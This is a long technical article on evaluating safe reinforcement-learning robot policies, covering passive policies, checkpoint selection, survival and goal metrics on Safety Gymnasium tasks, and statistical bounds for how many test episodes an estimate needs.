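With Car at level 1 and no penalty, plain PPO had slightly better average return, episode length and survival than RAREID. But survival varied more across the five seeds with PPO (standard deviation 0.22) than with RAREID (0.06). Scherer counts the lower variation as an improvement in safety because it makes the method more reliable.

In an invented example, one training method produces four policies that survive 95 per cent of the time and a fifth that survives 46 per cent, while another produces five policies that survive between 75 and 90 per cent of the time. The two methods have nearly the same average survival, but the standard deviation is 0.22 for the first and could be 0.06 for the second. Someone who trains a single policy with the first method has a one-in-five chance of getting one that crashes more than half the time, whereas none of the second method's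 policies crashes that often.

If the same person can train five policies with the first method and test them all, they can identify the bad one, and the other four are better than any policy the second method produced. Low variation between policies therefore matters most when training takes a lot of resources or testing is poor. With a simulator and enough computing time, the quality of the best policy may matter more.

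The difference between 0.22 and 0.06 is too large for test error alone to explain. If a policy's true survival probability is 0.85, estimates from 100 episodes have a standard deviation of about 0.04, which accounts for a good part of RAREID's 0.06 but very little of PPO's 0.22. However, a standard deviation from five seeds depends heavily on each seed, and one poor run is enough to produce a value like PPO's. More seeds would be needed to tell whether such runs are common with PPO or happened by chance. RAREID with PPO also varied less than plain PPO with Car at level 2 and Point at level 1, but much more with Point at level 2. With the penalty, RAREID no longer reduced the variation with Car at level 1.

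### What return and episode length add

At level 0, only mean return, of the three metrics, can distinguish between policies. It also shows that SAC didn't achieve perfect survival with Point at level 2 by standing still, which would have earned about 0. Its policies earned more than the RARE variants that crashed.

Return depends on both how well the robot drives and how long it lasts, so a high value of one can hide a low value of the other. In an invented comparison, a steady robot earns a reward of 0.04 per step and never crashes. A fast one earns 0.05 per step but crashes in 30 per cent of episodes, at step 200 on average.

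| Policy | Mean return | Mean length | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20.0 | 500 | 1.00 |
| Fast | 20.5 | 410 | 0.70 |
| Parked | 0 | 500 | 1.00 |

The fast robot has the highest return of the three by 0.5, although it crashes in nearly a third of its episodes. That difference is smaller than the tolerance of 1 that Scherer used, so a test might well reverse the order. Dividing return by episode length gives the reward per step and shows that the fast robot's advantage is its speed.

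Episode length also shows when the crashes happen. Only a crash can end an episode early, so

mean crash step = (mean length − 500 × survival) / (1 − survival).

For the fast robot this is (410 − 350) / 0.30 = 200. A value of 20 would suggest that the robot drives from the centre straight through a wall, whereas 400 would mean that it usually completes many laps before making a mistake. An engineer would look for different faults in the two cases. With a tolerance of 25 steps, the formula is of little use when survival is close to 1, because at a survival probability of 0.95, moving every crash from the first step to the last changes the mean length by only about 25 steps.

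As a rough example, the episode lengths of the PPO policies with Car at level 1 had a standard deviation of 43 steps, against 24 for RAREID. If all the PPO crashes had come at the start, the standard deviation of 0.22 in survival would have produced a standard deviation of about 110 steps in episode length. The policies that crashed more often therefore probably drove for a while before crashing.

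### Choosing the checkpoint by reward

All these results describe the checkpoint with the highest training reward in each run, which may not have been the safest one. If one run had produced both the steady and the fast robot at different times, selecting by reward would have kept the fast one. This selection is more likely to miss a safer policy on Circle than on many other tasks, because a policy that drives closer to the wall earns more reward until it crashes. The thesis doesn't give test results for the other checkpoints, so it doesn't show how often a safer policy was available.

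The rule has another weakness for RARE, whose training reward includes episodes that began in saved states. These states may be right on the edge, where the robot gets high reward from the first step, or just in front of a wall. The final test always starts at the centre, so the checkpoint with the highest training reward may not be the best one from there. The plain algorithms avoid this problem because they start every training episode at the centre. With Point at level 2 and no penalty, RAREID with PPO crashed less often than plain PPO during training but survived less often in the test. A poor choice of checkpoint could have caused this reversal, but other explanations are possible.

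A tester who cares mainly about safety could set a minimum return and choose the checkpoint with the highest survival probability among those that meet it. The minimum is necessary to exclude the parked robot. Testing each of a run's 20 checkpoints for 100 episodes would take up to a million steps, as many as the training, so testing only the few with the highest training reward may be sensible. The chosen policy then needs another test on new episodes, because the highest of several estimates is likely to be too high by luck.

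## The Goal task, where a new goal follows each one reached

Unlike Circle, the Goal task gives the robot a target to reach, but a new target replaces each one it reaches. According to *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the same task, the rest of the layout stays the same when the target moves. As on Circle, Scherer ended each episode at the first cost, but the step limit here is 1,000.

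At level 0, the map contains only the robot and the target. Level 1 adds eight hazards, circles that the robot must not touch, and one vase, a small box that only slows it down. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases spread over a larger area, and touching a vase at this level also counts as a crash.

The benchmark gives a reward of 1 for each target reached, plus a distance reward at every step for getting closer. Moving away subtracts the same amount, so driving back and forth adds nothing. By the time the robot reaches a target, its distance rewards add up to roughly the distance it had to cover. A robot that stands still has a return of 0, and one that reaches no target and ends up further away than it began has a negative return.

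Scherer also trained policies with a sparse reward, which leaves out the distance part. Each target then earned 1, 5 or 10, depending on the experiment, and a crash cost 2.5. Under these rules the return is close to a count of goals:

mean return = goal reward × mean number of goals − 2.5 × (1 − survival probability).

The formula isn't in the thesis but follows from the rules. It assumes that the tests didn't discount the return, which is almost certain because with ordinary discounting the highest returns would require reaching a new goal every few steps.

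### At least one goal

The results for Car at level 1 suggest that the share of episodes with at least one goal would reveal little about competent policies. With a goal reward of 5, plain SAC had a mean return of 64.32, SAC with RAREID 55.97 and SAC with RAREPR 47.12. Dividing by 5 gives roughly 13, 11 and 9 goals per episode. Because crash penalties reduce the return, each actual count could be higher by at most half a goal.

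These averages don't determine how many episodes had at least one goal. For a rough estimate, suppose the robot always has the same chance q of reaching one more goal before the episode ends. An average of m goals then means q = m / (m + 1), and the probability of at least k goals is q^k.

| Method | Mean goals | At least 1 goal | At least 10 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 12.9 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
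| SAC with RAREID | 11.2 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| SAC with RAREPR | 9.4 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

Plain SAC reached over a third more goals than SAC with RAREPR, yet their estimated probabilities of reaching at least one goal differ by less than 0.03. A test with the tolerance of 0.1 that Scherer used for survival wouldn't detect this difference. If most episodes ended at the step limit, the number of goals would probably vary less than the estimate assumes, and the three probabilities would be even closer to 1.

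### One run per method

Scherer trained each Goal policy for five million steps but had time for only one seed per method. On Circle, the standard deviation between seeds reached 0.22 for one set of PPO policies, so a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 between two single runs on Goal may be due to chance.

Whether RAREID improved survival depended on the reward. Under the benchmark's own reward, PPO survived slightly more often with RAREID than without it, for both robots at both levels with obstacles. Under the sparse reward with 5 per goal, PPO survived less often with RAREID in all four cases. When Scherer kept the distance reward and added the crash penalty, SAC survived more often with RAREID in all four cases. Without that penalty, plain SAC survived far more often than SAC with RAREID for Point at level 2.

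RARE was also at a disadvantage on this task because its archive sorted saved states by the robot's position alone. On Goal, the same position can be safe in one layout and right beside a hazard in another, but the archive grouped both cases together. Scherer says this may have made it harder for RARE to identify critical states.

### The safer policy reached fewer goals

Survival and return disagreed most for Car at level 2, with the sparse reward of 5 per goal. The first three rows of the table come from the thesis, and the others are calculated from them.

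| Measure | PPO | PPO with RAREID |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 1.30 | 5.58 |
| Mean episode length | 929 | 524 |
| Survival probability | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Goals per episode | 0.34 | 1.44 |
| Goals per crash | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Goals per 1,000 steps | 0.36 | 2.7 |
| Crashes per 1,000 steps | 0.16 | 1.2 |

Plain PPO has a much higher survival probability, but its return stayed close to 0 throughout training. Scherer therefore doubts that it is the better policy and concludes that it probably survived by doing little. Scherer identifies this as a general weakness of both survival probability and episode length, since a policy can score well on either by doing little.

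The numbers support this reading. The share of episodes with at least one goal can't exceed the average number of goals per episode, so the PPO policy reached a goal in at most 34 per cent of its episodes. It survived 85 per cent of them, so at least 51 per cent ended safely without a goal. With the least favourable errors the tolerances allow, that minimum would be 16 per cent. The robot wasn't always parked, though, because it sometimes reached a goal and sometimes crashed.

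Scherer also infers that the other policy consistently reached one goal, because its average return of 5.58 is more than one goal is worth. An average can't show this, because under the constant-chance estimate used for SAC, a policy that averaged 1.44 goals would reach none in about 41 per cent of episodes.

The two policies are almost equal in goals per crash:

goals per crash = mean number of goals / (1 − survival probability).

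PPO reached 0.335 / 0.15 = 2.23 goals per crash, and PPO with RAREID reached 1.436 / 0.64 = 2.24. Per step, PPO with RAREID both reached goals and crashed about 7.6 times as often as plain PPO. Plain PPO therefore survives a fixed number of steps more often mainly because it reaches fewer goals in that time. Suppose a warehouse needs 100 deliveries and restarts the robot after every crash. Either policy would crash about 45 times, but plain PPO would need about 277,000 steps and PPO with RAREID about 36,500.

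The equality could easily be a coincidence. Scherer's tolerances were 1 for return and 0.1 for survival probability. PPO's true return could lie between 0.30 and 2.30 and its survival probability between 0.75 and 0.95, which puts its goals per crash between 0.7 and 9.7. The range for the RARE policy is 1.7 to 2.9. PPO's range is wide because its estimated crash probability is only 0.15, so an error of 0.1 can make the estimate three times too high or well below the true value. The actual errors may be smaller than the tolerances, but the test doesn't show which policy reached more goals per crash. A second seed could change both figures further.

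### When doing little pays

When the goal reward is 5, a policy that reaches 2.2 goals per crash earns 11 for every 2.5 it loses. With a goal reward of 1, it earns 2.2 and loses 2.5, so standing still would give a higher return. In the experiments with the smaller reward, every algorithm had a negative average return at level 2. Scherer takes this as a sign that the policies hadn't learned the task and that their high safety scores came from inaction.

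A negative return wouldn't prove that without high survival. If the RARE policy from the table had driven the same way with a goal reward of 1, its return would have been −0.16, even though it was far from passive. But at a high survival probability, such as 0.95, a negative return is possible only with fewer than 0.125 goals per episode.

Early in training, passivity can yield more reward than driving, even when the goal reward is 5. A new policy that reaches fewer than one goal for every two crashes loses more reward than it gains, so training pushes it to do less. Once it hardly moves, it rarely reaches a goal and so has little chance to learn that driving can be better. Restarting from saved states may have helped the RARE policy overcome this passivity, as in MiniGrid. This would explain its higher return, but with only one seed, that is a guess.

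*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) describes a related trap in algorithms that do receive a separate cost signal. In its example, the agent first chooses whether to enter a state where it can earn a reward. In that state, one action is safe and the other can incur a cost. A policy that hasn't yet learned which is which can reduce its cost fastest by staying away. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an older algorithm, does this when the permitted cost is 0, because it ignores the reward until the policy meets the limit. The probability of entering the state never rises, although entering and then choosing the safe action would incur no cost.

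SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest cost reduction available, 75 per cent in the main experiments. The rest of the update can go towards increasing reward, so the policy can learn the safe action in a state instead of avoiding that state. For problems with a finite number of states, Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version reaches the lowest possible cost and then the highest reward available at that cost. The proof doesn't hold for the version they tested, because it uses approximations.

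### Combining goals and survival

The simplest remedy is to report task performance and safety side by side. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) reports the probabilities of reaching the goal and of entering an unsafe state in a grid world and a driving task. Its method had a higher probability of reaching the goal than its two competitors and zero probability of entering an unsafe state, so it was better on both measures, which settles the comparison. Reporting both measures doesn't settle which of Scherer's two policies is better, because each is better on one, but it does reveal the conflict.

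Goals per crash gives a single ranking and suits work where the number of deliveries matters and the damage from each crash is known. But it ignores speed and rewards extreme caution. A policy that reached one goal in 100 episodes and never crashed would have an infinite score. A policy that never moved would have an undefined score, 0 divided by 0.

Using the probability of reaching at least k goals avoids the division. In the SAC example, raising k from 1 to 10 increased the gap between the best and worst policy from less than 0.03 to about 0.11. But if k is too high, every policy scores close to 0 and the measure again fails to separate them. The choice of k should therefore depend on the job. For instance, k could be the number of deliveries on one battery charge.

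This probability counts an episode as a success even if the robot crashes after reaching its k goals. A tester can also require the robot to survive all 1,000 steps. For k = 1, the PPO policy would then score at most 0.34, because it reached a goal in at most that share of episodes. The RARE policy would score at most 0.36, its survival probability. PPO's large advantage in survival would disappear or at least become much smaller. The tester would need each episode's goal count and outcome, not just the averages, to tell which policy would score higher.

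A tester can also require a minimum return before comparing safety, as in the choice of checkpoints on Circle. Wagner and colleagues use a version of this rule on the Goal task at level 2. Their safety probability is the share of episodes without any cost, which equals survival probability under Scherer's rules. Their safe reward is the average return, counting every episode with a violation as 0. They mark the best safety probability only among methods with a positive safe reward, and the best safe reward only among methods that are safe in at least half of their episodes. The table shows six of the eleven methods they tested with Car, each averaged over five seeds.

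| Method | Mean return | Mean cost | Safety probability | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | −2.1 | 8.5 | 0.89 | −1.9 |
| CPO | −0.89 | 13 | 0.82 | −0.73 |
| RCPO | 0.29 | 16 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| SB-TRPO | 2.1 | 18 | 0.66 | 1.4 |
| FOCOPS | 6.0 | 86 | 0.27 | 1.6 |
| CUP | 6.1 | 110 | 0.15 | 0.93 |

Among these six methods, a higher return always comes with a lower safety probability. The two safest earned less than the 0 that a motionless robot would have earned. The distance reward measures progress towards the target, so C-TRPO's return of −2.1 means that its robots ended up, on average, at least two units further from their target than when they set out for it. They apparently drove away from both the obstacles and the target, which the task allows because it doesn't limit where the robot can go. A passive policy in this task can therefore move a great deal, and a tester who looked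 only for motionless robots would miss it.

Safe reward also has a flaw when returns are negative, because a violation then improves the score. An episode with a return of −2 counts as −2 if it was safe but as 0 if the robot hit something. This is why C-TRPO's safe reward is slightly higher than its mean return. Requiring a positive safe reward keeps methods like C-TRPO out of the safety comparison.

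A limit of 0 can also exclude methods almost at random. With Point, RCPO missed the limit with a safety probability of 0.85 and a safe reward of −0.012, while TRPO-Lagrangian passed with 0.79 and 0.09. The standard deviations between seeds were 0.37 and 0.29, so repeating the experiment could easily reverse which one qualified.

The same limit wouldn't have ruled out Scherer's passive policy, whose return of 1.30 is positive, but a minimum of one goal per episode would have. Plain PPO falls short of that minimum with 0.34 goals, and the RARE policy passes with 1.44. This result is much more robust than the comparison of goals per crash, because within Scherer's tolerances PPO averages at most 0.59 goals and the RARE policy at least 1.19. It shows only that PPO's 0.85 shouldn't count as a success at the task, not that the RARE policy is fit for use, since that policy still crashes in 64 per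 cent of episodes.

The tester has to set the minimum before seeing the results, since plain PPO would have qualified and won with a minimum of 0.3 goals. Stating the minimum in goals is also better than stating it in return, because return depends on the reward values and already includes the crash penalty.

Without a stated minimum, researchers choose for themselves which policies to describe as passive. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reports a Safety Gymnasium experiment in which a competing method, VICRL, cut the cost by 88 per cent compared with ordinary SAC but had a return of −14.12. The paper calls this a complete collapse in task performance. Its own method, SafeQIL, had a return of −3.81, and the paper describes the result as a performing policy. If the reward works as in the Goal task, a robot that stayed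 still would have had a higher return than either method.

### Penalising passivity during training

Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, try to prevent passivity while the policy is still learning. One network chooses an action to maximise reward. A second network, the regulator, multiplies each motor command by a factor ρ between 0 and 1, depending on how much future cost it expects. A regulator trained only to reduce cost could set every factor to 0 and halt the robot. Its loss, the quantity that training minimises, therefore has two parts:

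loss = β × predicted cost − λ × log ρ.

The second part grows without limit as ρ approaches 0. The constants β and λ set the regulator's trade-off between cost and movement. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, β = 10 and λ = 0.0015 gave the best balance, while larger values of λ led to larger actions and more violations.

The penalty rules out a factor of exactly 0 but not one very close to it. If we assume for simplicity that the predicted cost is proportional to ρ and equals c at full strength, the loss is lowest at ρ = λ / (βc). With the values above, a c of only 0.01 would reduce the motor commands to 1.5 per cent of their original strength. In Dawood and colleagues' experiments, however, the cost arises only when a robot exceeds a speed limit, so it can disappear once the robot slows down enough. Reducing the commands further would then not lower the loss.

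Dawood and colleagues tested the regulator on five such speed-limit tasks, with three training runs per method. Its largest advantage was on a two-legged walker, where one competing method accumulated 126 times as much cost. Its returns were usually higher too, though not against every competitor. The method assumes that small actions are safer than large ones. This should also be true in the Goal task, where the hazards don't move towards the robot, but they didn't test the method there.

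Dawood and colleagues compare methods by the return-to-cost ratio, which divides the total return by the cost accumulated during training. It resembles goals per crash but includes every violation the agent made while learning, so an agent that crashed often at first and then became perfectly safe could have a poor ratio. The ratio also misleads when the return is negative, since more cost then brings it closer to 0 and makes it look better. One competing method moved in the wrong direction on the swimming task, and Dawood and colleagues left it out of that plot because its returns were negative.

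The graphs divide the return by the logarithm of the cost to make differences easier to see, but this also makes the differences look smaller. At the same return, cutting the cost from 1,000 to 100 multiplies the ratio of return to cost by 10 but the plotted ratio by only 1.5.

On the Goal task, a passive policy could still avoid the regulator's penalty entirely by driving the robot in circles at full power in an empty corner. The penalty depends on the strength of the motor commands, not on progress towards the target.

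## How many test episodes a survival figure needs

On the Goal task, a tolerance of 0.1 in survival was too coarse to show which of two policies reached more goals per crash. Running more episodes gives a finer estimate, but making it ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many episodes. The number needed also depends on whether the tester wants to estimate survival, rule out a certain failure rate or compare two policies. Calculations below without a named source are derived from the formulas, not taken from a publication.

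### From a tolerance to a number of episodes

A test episode is like the toss of a biased coin. It counts as 1 if the policy survives to the horizon and 0 if it fails. Let p be the true survival probability and p̂ the share of n episodes that survive. For any positive number λ,

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−λnε) × E[e^(λn(p̂ − p))],

because the exponential inside the average is at least e^(λnε) whenever the estimate is too high by ε or more. The episodes are independent, so the average is a product of n factors, one per episode, and each factor is at most e^(λ²/8) whatever the value of p. The right-hand side is then at most e^(−λnε + nλ²/8), which is smallest at λ = 4ε:

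P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

The same limit applies to estimates that are too low, so the probability of an error in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to the error rate κ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/κ) / (2ε²).

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) traces this bound to a 1959 proof by Okamoto. The bound is often named after Hoeffding, who extended it to other quantities with a limited range.

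| Tolerance ε | Episodes for κ = 0.05 | Episodes for κ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | 265 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 |

Cutting the error rate from 5 to 1 per cent takes about 44 per cent more episodes, while halving the tolerance takes four times as many. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of states, so 185 episodes are enough whether the policy controls a cart in a storeroom or a humanoid with 21 joints.

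The horizon matters because every episode ends after at most H steps, so the tester always learns whether the policy survived. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, explain that a property without a step limit is much harder to test, because a finite run may not settle it. The tester then needs to know something about the system, such as the smallest probability of any transition. Testing a claim that a robot will never crash therefore requires knowledge that testing a claim about 1,000 steps does not.

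The formula also assumes independent episodes. Twenty simulators that start with the same random seed may produce twenty copies of one episode, which should be counted only once.

### What a clean record shows

The Okamoto bound must hold for every possible p, including the worst case of 0.5, so it requires more episodes than necessary for a policy that rarely fails. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact probabilities of the possible results. It contains every survival probability under which the observed number of failures would not be too unlikely. For ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, Budde and colleagues give a worst case of 9,701 episodes, about half the Okamoto figure. With that many episodes and an estimate of 0.93, the interval would extend only about 0.005 on either side of the estimate.

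*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) gives the example of a die that may be biased. If a particular number has not come up in five throws, then at 90 per cent confidence the upper limit on its probability is 0.55 using Hoeffding's inequality and 0.45 using the Clopper–Pearson interval. The paper itself estimates every transition probability in an unknown model. For that task, better intervals combined with knowledge of the model's structure reduced the number of samples by up to a factor of 100.

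The exact calculation is especially simple when no episode fails. If the failure rate is u, the chance of n clean episodes is (1 − u)^n. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the u for which this chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − u)^n = 0.05.

For 100 episodes without a failure, u is 3.0 per cent. The upper limit of the standard two-sided interval is 3.6 per cent, because half of the permitted error is assigned to the lower limit. A tester who only wants an upper limit on the failure rate can use the one-sided figure, but should choose it before the test.

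For larger n, the one-sided limit is close to 3/n. Showing that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 episodes therefore takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure (exactly 2,995). The one-sided Okamoto bound is looser and would require about 1.5 million. The textbook interval based on the sample variance is too narrow when no episode fails. The sample variance is then 0, so the interval has zero width and puts the failure rate at exactly 0, whether the test ran ten episodes or 10,000.

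A policy can meet the safety requirement and still not pass the test. One that fails once in 10,000 episodes is ten times safer than the test requires, but has only a 74 per cent chance of completing 2,995 episodes without a failure. After one failure, the tester can't add episodes until the upper confidence limit falls below 1 in 1,000 again, because the 95 per cent confidence holds only if the number of episodes was fixed in advance. A test planned to allow one failure would need about 4,740 episodes.

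### Why return needs more

Survival lies between 0 and 1 by definition, whereas the range of the return depends on the task. If every return lies between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives

n ≥ (b − a)² × ln(2/κ) / (2ε²).

The storeroom cart's return lies between −5 and 10, so estimating its mean to within 0.5 takes 1,660 episodes. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) recommends testing neural policies this way rather than counting how often they choose the same action as an expert. In Frozen Lake, a grid game with holes in the ice, a policy could agree with the expert in every state but one and still fall into a hole.

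On the Goal task, the upper limit on return is less clear because it depends on how many targets a robot can reach in 1,000 steps. If it can reach at most 30, with 5 points per target and a crash penalty of 2.5, the return lies between −2.5 and 150, and estimating the mean to within 1 takes 42,895 episodes. Scherer used that tolerance for return and a tolerance of 0.1 for survival, which takes 185 episodes. Discounting can help by limiting the total. If no reward is larger than 1 and γ is 0.99, the discounted return can't exceed 100, however long the episode lasts.

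Most testers avoid the question of range by calculating an interval from the sample variance:

mean return ± 1.96 × (sample standard deviation) / √n.

This holds only approximately, and it can fail badly when a rare event has a large effect on the mean. Budde and colleagues give an example in which the average depends on a large reward that about one run in 1,000 earns. With 500 runs per test, nominal 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true mean only about 39 per cent of the time, because in 61 per cent of such tests no run earns the reward. A crash penalty of 1,000 that a robot incurs once in 1,000 episodes would cause the same problem, and the tester would overrate the policy.

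The shortfall is less extreme on ordinary models. On 44 benchmark cases with 1,000 runs per test, the variance-based interval fell significantly short of its stated confidence in ten, with a lowest coverage of 90.8 per cent. That may be acceptable for a rough estimate of the return, but it does not meet the guarantee that DSMC is meant to provide.

For a fixed number of episodes, Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which also needs a known range but makes better use of the data. The tester calculates the share of returns to replace, √(ln(2/κ)/(2n)), which is 5 per cent for n = 738 episodes and κ = 0.05. For the lower limit, the tester replaces the highest 5 per cent of the returns with the lowest possible value and takes the average. For the upper limit, the tester instead replaces the lowest 5 per cent with the highest possible value before averaging.

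If every return in the test is 10 and the possible range is 0 to 150, the confidence limits on the mean return are 9.5 and 17, compared with 2.5 and 17.5 from Hoeffding's inequality. The lower limit improves more because the returns are much closer to the bottom of the range. On the benchmark cases, Hoeffding's intervals were on average 1.72 times as wide.

Another option is to measure a quantity that is naturally bounded. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) compares a neural controller with a slower reference controller. For each episode, it divides the difference in cost by the larger of the two costs, which gives a number between 0 and 1. Statistical bounds then apply without assuming a maximum cost, but the relative difference can be large even when both costs are tiny.

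### Stopping when the interval looks narrow

A policy that nearly always survives may need fewer test episodes than the worst case requires. Testers could recalculate the interval after every episode and stop once it is narrow enough, but at any actual tolerance the error rate can then be higher than stated. Chow and Robbins showed in 1965 that the error rate approaches the stated one as the tolerance shrinks towards 0.

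Stopping a test once the confidence interval is narrow enough can overstate survival, because a lucky run of episodes also narrows the interval. Suppose a policy survives 98 per cent of the time, the tolerance is 0.01 and the tester runs at least 100 episodes. In 13 per cent of tests, the first 100 episodes all end safely. The sample variance is then 0, so the test stops with an estimate of 1.00, which is off by twice the tolerance. This case alone exceeds the permitted error rate of 5 per cent. An unlucky start widens the interval, so the test continues until later episodes correct the estimate.

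Budde and colleagues measured the effect on their 44 expected-reward cases. In 16 of them, stopping this way produced intervals that contained the true value significantly less than 95 per cent of the time, and in the worst case only 72.3 per cent of the time. Computing a Clopper–Pearson interval after every episode instead of the variance-based one doesn't solve the problem, because each extra look is another chance to stop on a misleading result.

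There are several sound ways to save episodes:

- The tester can run a pilot test first. Suppose 475 of 500 episodes survive. Using 1 of the permitted 5 percentage points of error for the pilot, the tester can conclude that survival is at least about 0.92. A second test with new episodes then has to work only for values in that range, and takes about 3,200 episodes for a tolerance of 0.01, compared with 9,701 without the pilot.
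- The tester can divide the permitted error between several planned looks. With κ = 0.05, the first look might get 0.025, the second 0.0125 and so on, each half of the one before. The sum never exceeds 0.05, so the tester may stop after any look. Someone who stops at the third pays for this flexibility with about 56 per cent more episodes under the Okamoto bound.
- If the only question is whether survival is high enough, the tester can use the sequential probability ratio test, which checks the evidence after every episode.

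*Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) also uses the shrinking shares. Its program tests batch after batch of randomly chosen policies, and the shares let the user interrupt it at any time without losing the guarantee.

As an example of the ratio test, suppose a policy is acceptable if it survives at least 95 per cent of episodes and unacceptable if it survives at most 90 per cent. The tester starts with the number 1 and multiplies it by 0.95/0.90 after each survival and by 0.05/0.10 after each crash. The policy passes if the number reaches 20 and fails if it falls to 1/20 or lower. The probability of passing an unacceptable policy is then at most 5 per cent, as is the probability of failing an acceptable one. A policy that never crashes passes after 56 episodes, and each crash means it needs about 13 more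 survivals to pass. Five crashes at the start are enough to fail it. If the true survival probability lies between 0.90 and 0.95, either verdict counts as acceptable. The test is fast, but it gives only a verdict and does not estimate the survival probability.

### Which rule DSMC uses

DSMC is defined by its guarantee, which different programs meet in different ways. Scherer gives confidence intervals and the Chernoff bound, which underlies the Okamoto formula, as examples of suitable techniques. Meerkamp's 738 runs per cell are exactly what the Okamoto formula gives when the tolerance and error rate are both 0.05, so that implementation almost certainly fixed the number in advance.

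It is harder to tell which stopping rule the original version of DSMC used. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), it requires a formal model of the task, written in the JANI language. It is part of the Modest Toolset, whose simulator, MODES, offers several stopping rules. Budde and colleagues list the defaults of an earlier version of MODES, but the list doesn't show which settings the Racetrack experiments used. Given a tolerance, that version used a method by Chen for probabilities, which appears to work in practice but lacks a full proof, and the Chow–Robbins rule for rewards, which is unsound. Only two of the ten tools in the survey that accept a tolerance for probabilities used a provably sound rule.

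Scherer's minimum of 100 episodes doesn't show which stopping rule the tests used. With a variance-based interval, 100 episodes always give a tolerance of 0.1 or better for survival at 95 per cent confidence, so the test could stop there unless return or episode length required more. The Okamoto bound would require 185 episodes for the same tolerance and confidence. The difference is harmless for survival, because by exact calculation the estimate from 100 episodes is off by more than 0.1 in only 3.5 per cent of tests when p is 0.5. It matters more for episode length, where a tolerance of 25 steps, or 5 per cent of the 500 steps on Circle, takes 738 episodes under Hoeffding's inequality.

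### One policy, one algorithm, one checkpoint

All these numbers describe how well a test measures one trained policy. A claim about a training algorithm also has to account for differences between training seeds, which more test episodes don't reduce.

On Circle, the survival of plain PPO with Car at level 1 had a standard deviation of 0.22 across five seeds. This gives the usual approximate 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 0.27 for the algorithm's average. The interval would hardly have changed if Scherer had tested each policy for 18,445 episodes instead of 100. By the Okamoto bound, guaranteeing the average to within 0.1 would take 185 seeds, with only one test episode each. A fixed number of test episodes is therefore better spread over many seeds, although training that many policies will usually take far more computation than testing them.

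Choosing the checkpoint with the best test result biases the survival figure upward, as mentioned for Circle, and the bias can be large. If 20 checkpoints all survive 90 per cent of the time and the tester runs 100 episodes with each, the highest estimate will be about 95 per cent on average. Scherer's survival figures don't have this bias, because checkpoints were chosen by training reward.

A tester who wants to choose by survival can keep all 20 estimates within the tolerance at once by dividing the error rate κ = 0.05 by 20 for each test. For a tolerance of 0.1, this raises the requirement from 185 to 335 episodes per checkpoint. If the tests are independent, the Šidák correction reduces this to 334. Because that is only one episode fewer, D'Argenio and colleagues use plain division throughout. Plain division also works when several measures come from the same episodes, as with Scherer's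 return, episode length and survival. Guaranteeing all three together would raise the survival requirement from 185 to 240 episodes.

The alternative is to test the winner on fresh episodes, as suggested for Circle. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* follows this principle by drawing its test episodes independently of both training and model selection. This takes fewer episodes when there are many candidates, but it shows only how good the winner is, not whether it was the best candidate.

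### Does 0.71 beat 0.70?

Suppose two policies have estimated survival probabilities of 0.71 and 0.70, each with a tolerance of 0.1. The first policy's true probability could be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.81, and the second's from 0.60 to 0.80. The first could be better by as much as 0.21 or worse by as much as 0.19, so the test provides almost no evidence about which is safer.

If two policies had true survival probabilities of 0.71 and 0.70, a test with 185 episodes each would put the worse policy ahead about 40 per cent of the time. To guarantee the correct ranking with 95 per cent confidence, each estimate would have to be within 0.005 of the true value, which takes 87,641 episodes per policy under the Okamoto bound. An ordinary significance test would need about 33,000 episodes per policy for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the two figures are averages over five seeds,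 no number of test episodes will settle which algorithm is better.

Larger differences take far fewer episodes to detect, and the tester can check the results as they come in and stop early. One way is to run the episodes in pairs, one with each policy, and ignore every pair in which both policies survive or both fail. If policy A is no safer than policy B, the chance that A is the survivor in any remaining pair is at most half. The tester starts with 1, multiplies by 1.5 when only A survives and by 0.5 when only B does, and declares A safer if the number ever reaches 20. The chance of doing so wrongly is at most 5 per cent, no matter how long the test continues.

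If A survives 95 per cent of the time and B 70 per cent, the test takes about 35 pairs on average to produce a verdict. If the rates are 71 and 70 per cent, the same multipliers would almost never produce one, because when only one policy survives, it is A just 51 per cent of the time. Multipliers of 1.024 and 0.976 work better for such a small difference, but the test would still take about 25,000 pairs on average. A difference of one percentage point is rarely worth that much simulation unless failures are very serious.

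### Failures too rare to wait for

An absolute tolerance is of little use when failures are rare. With a tolerance of 0.01, evaluators can't distinguish a policy that crashes once in 1,000 episodes from one that crashes once in a million. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, therefore looked for estimates within a factor of 3 of the true failure rate. They tested policies on two simulated tasks: driving a car around randomly generated tracks without hitting a wall, and keeping a humanoid standing from various starting poses.

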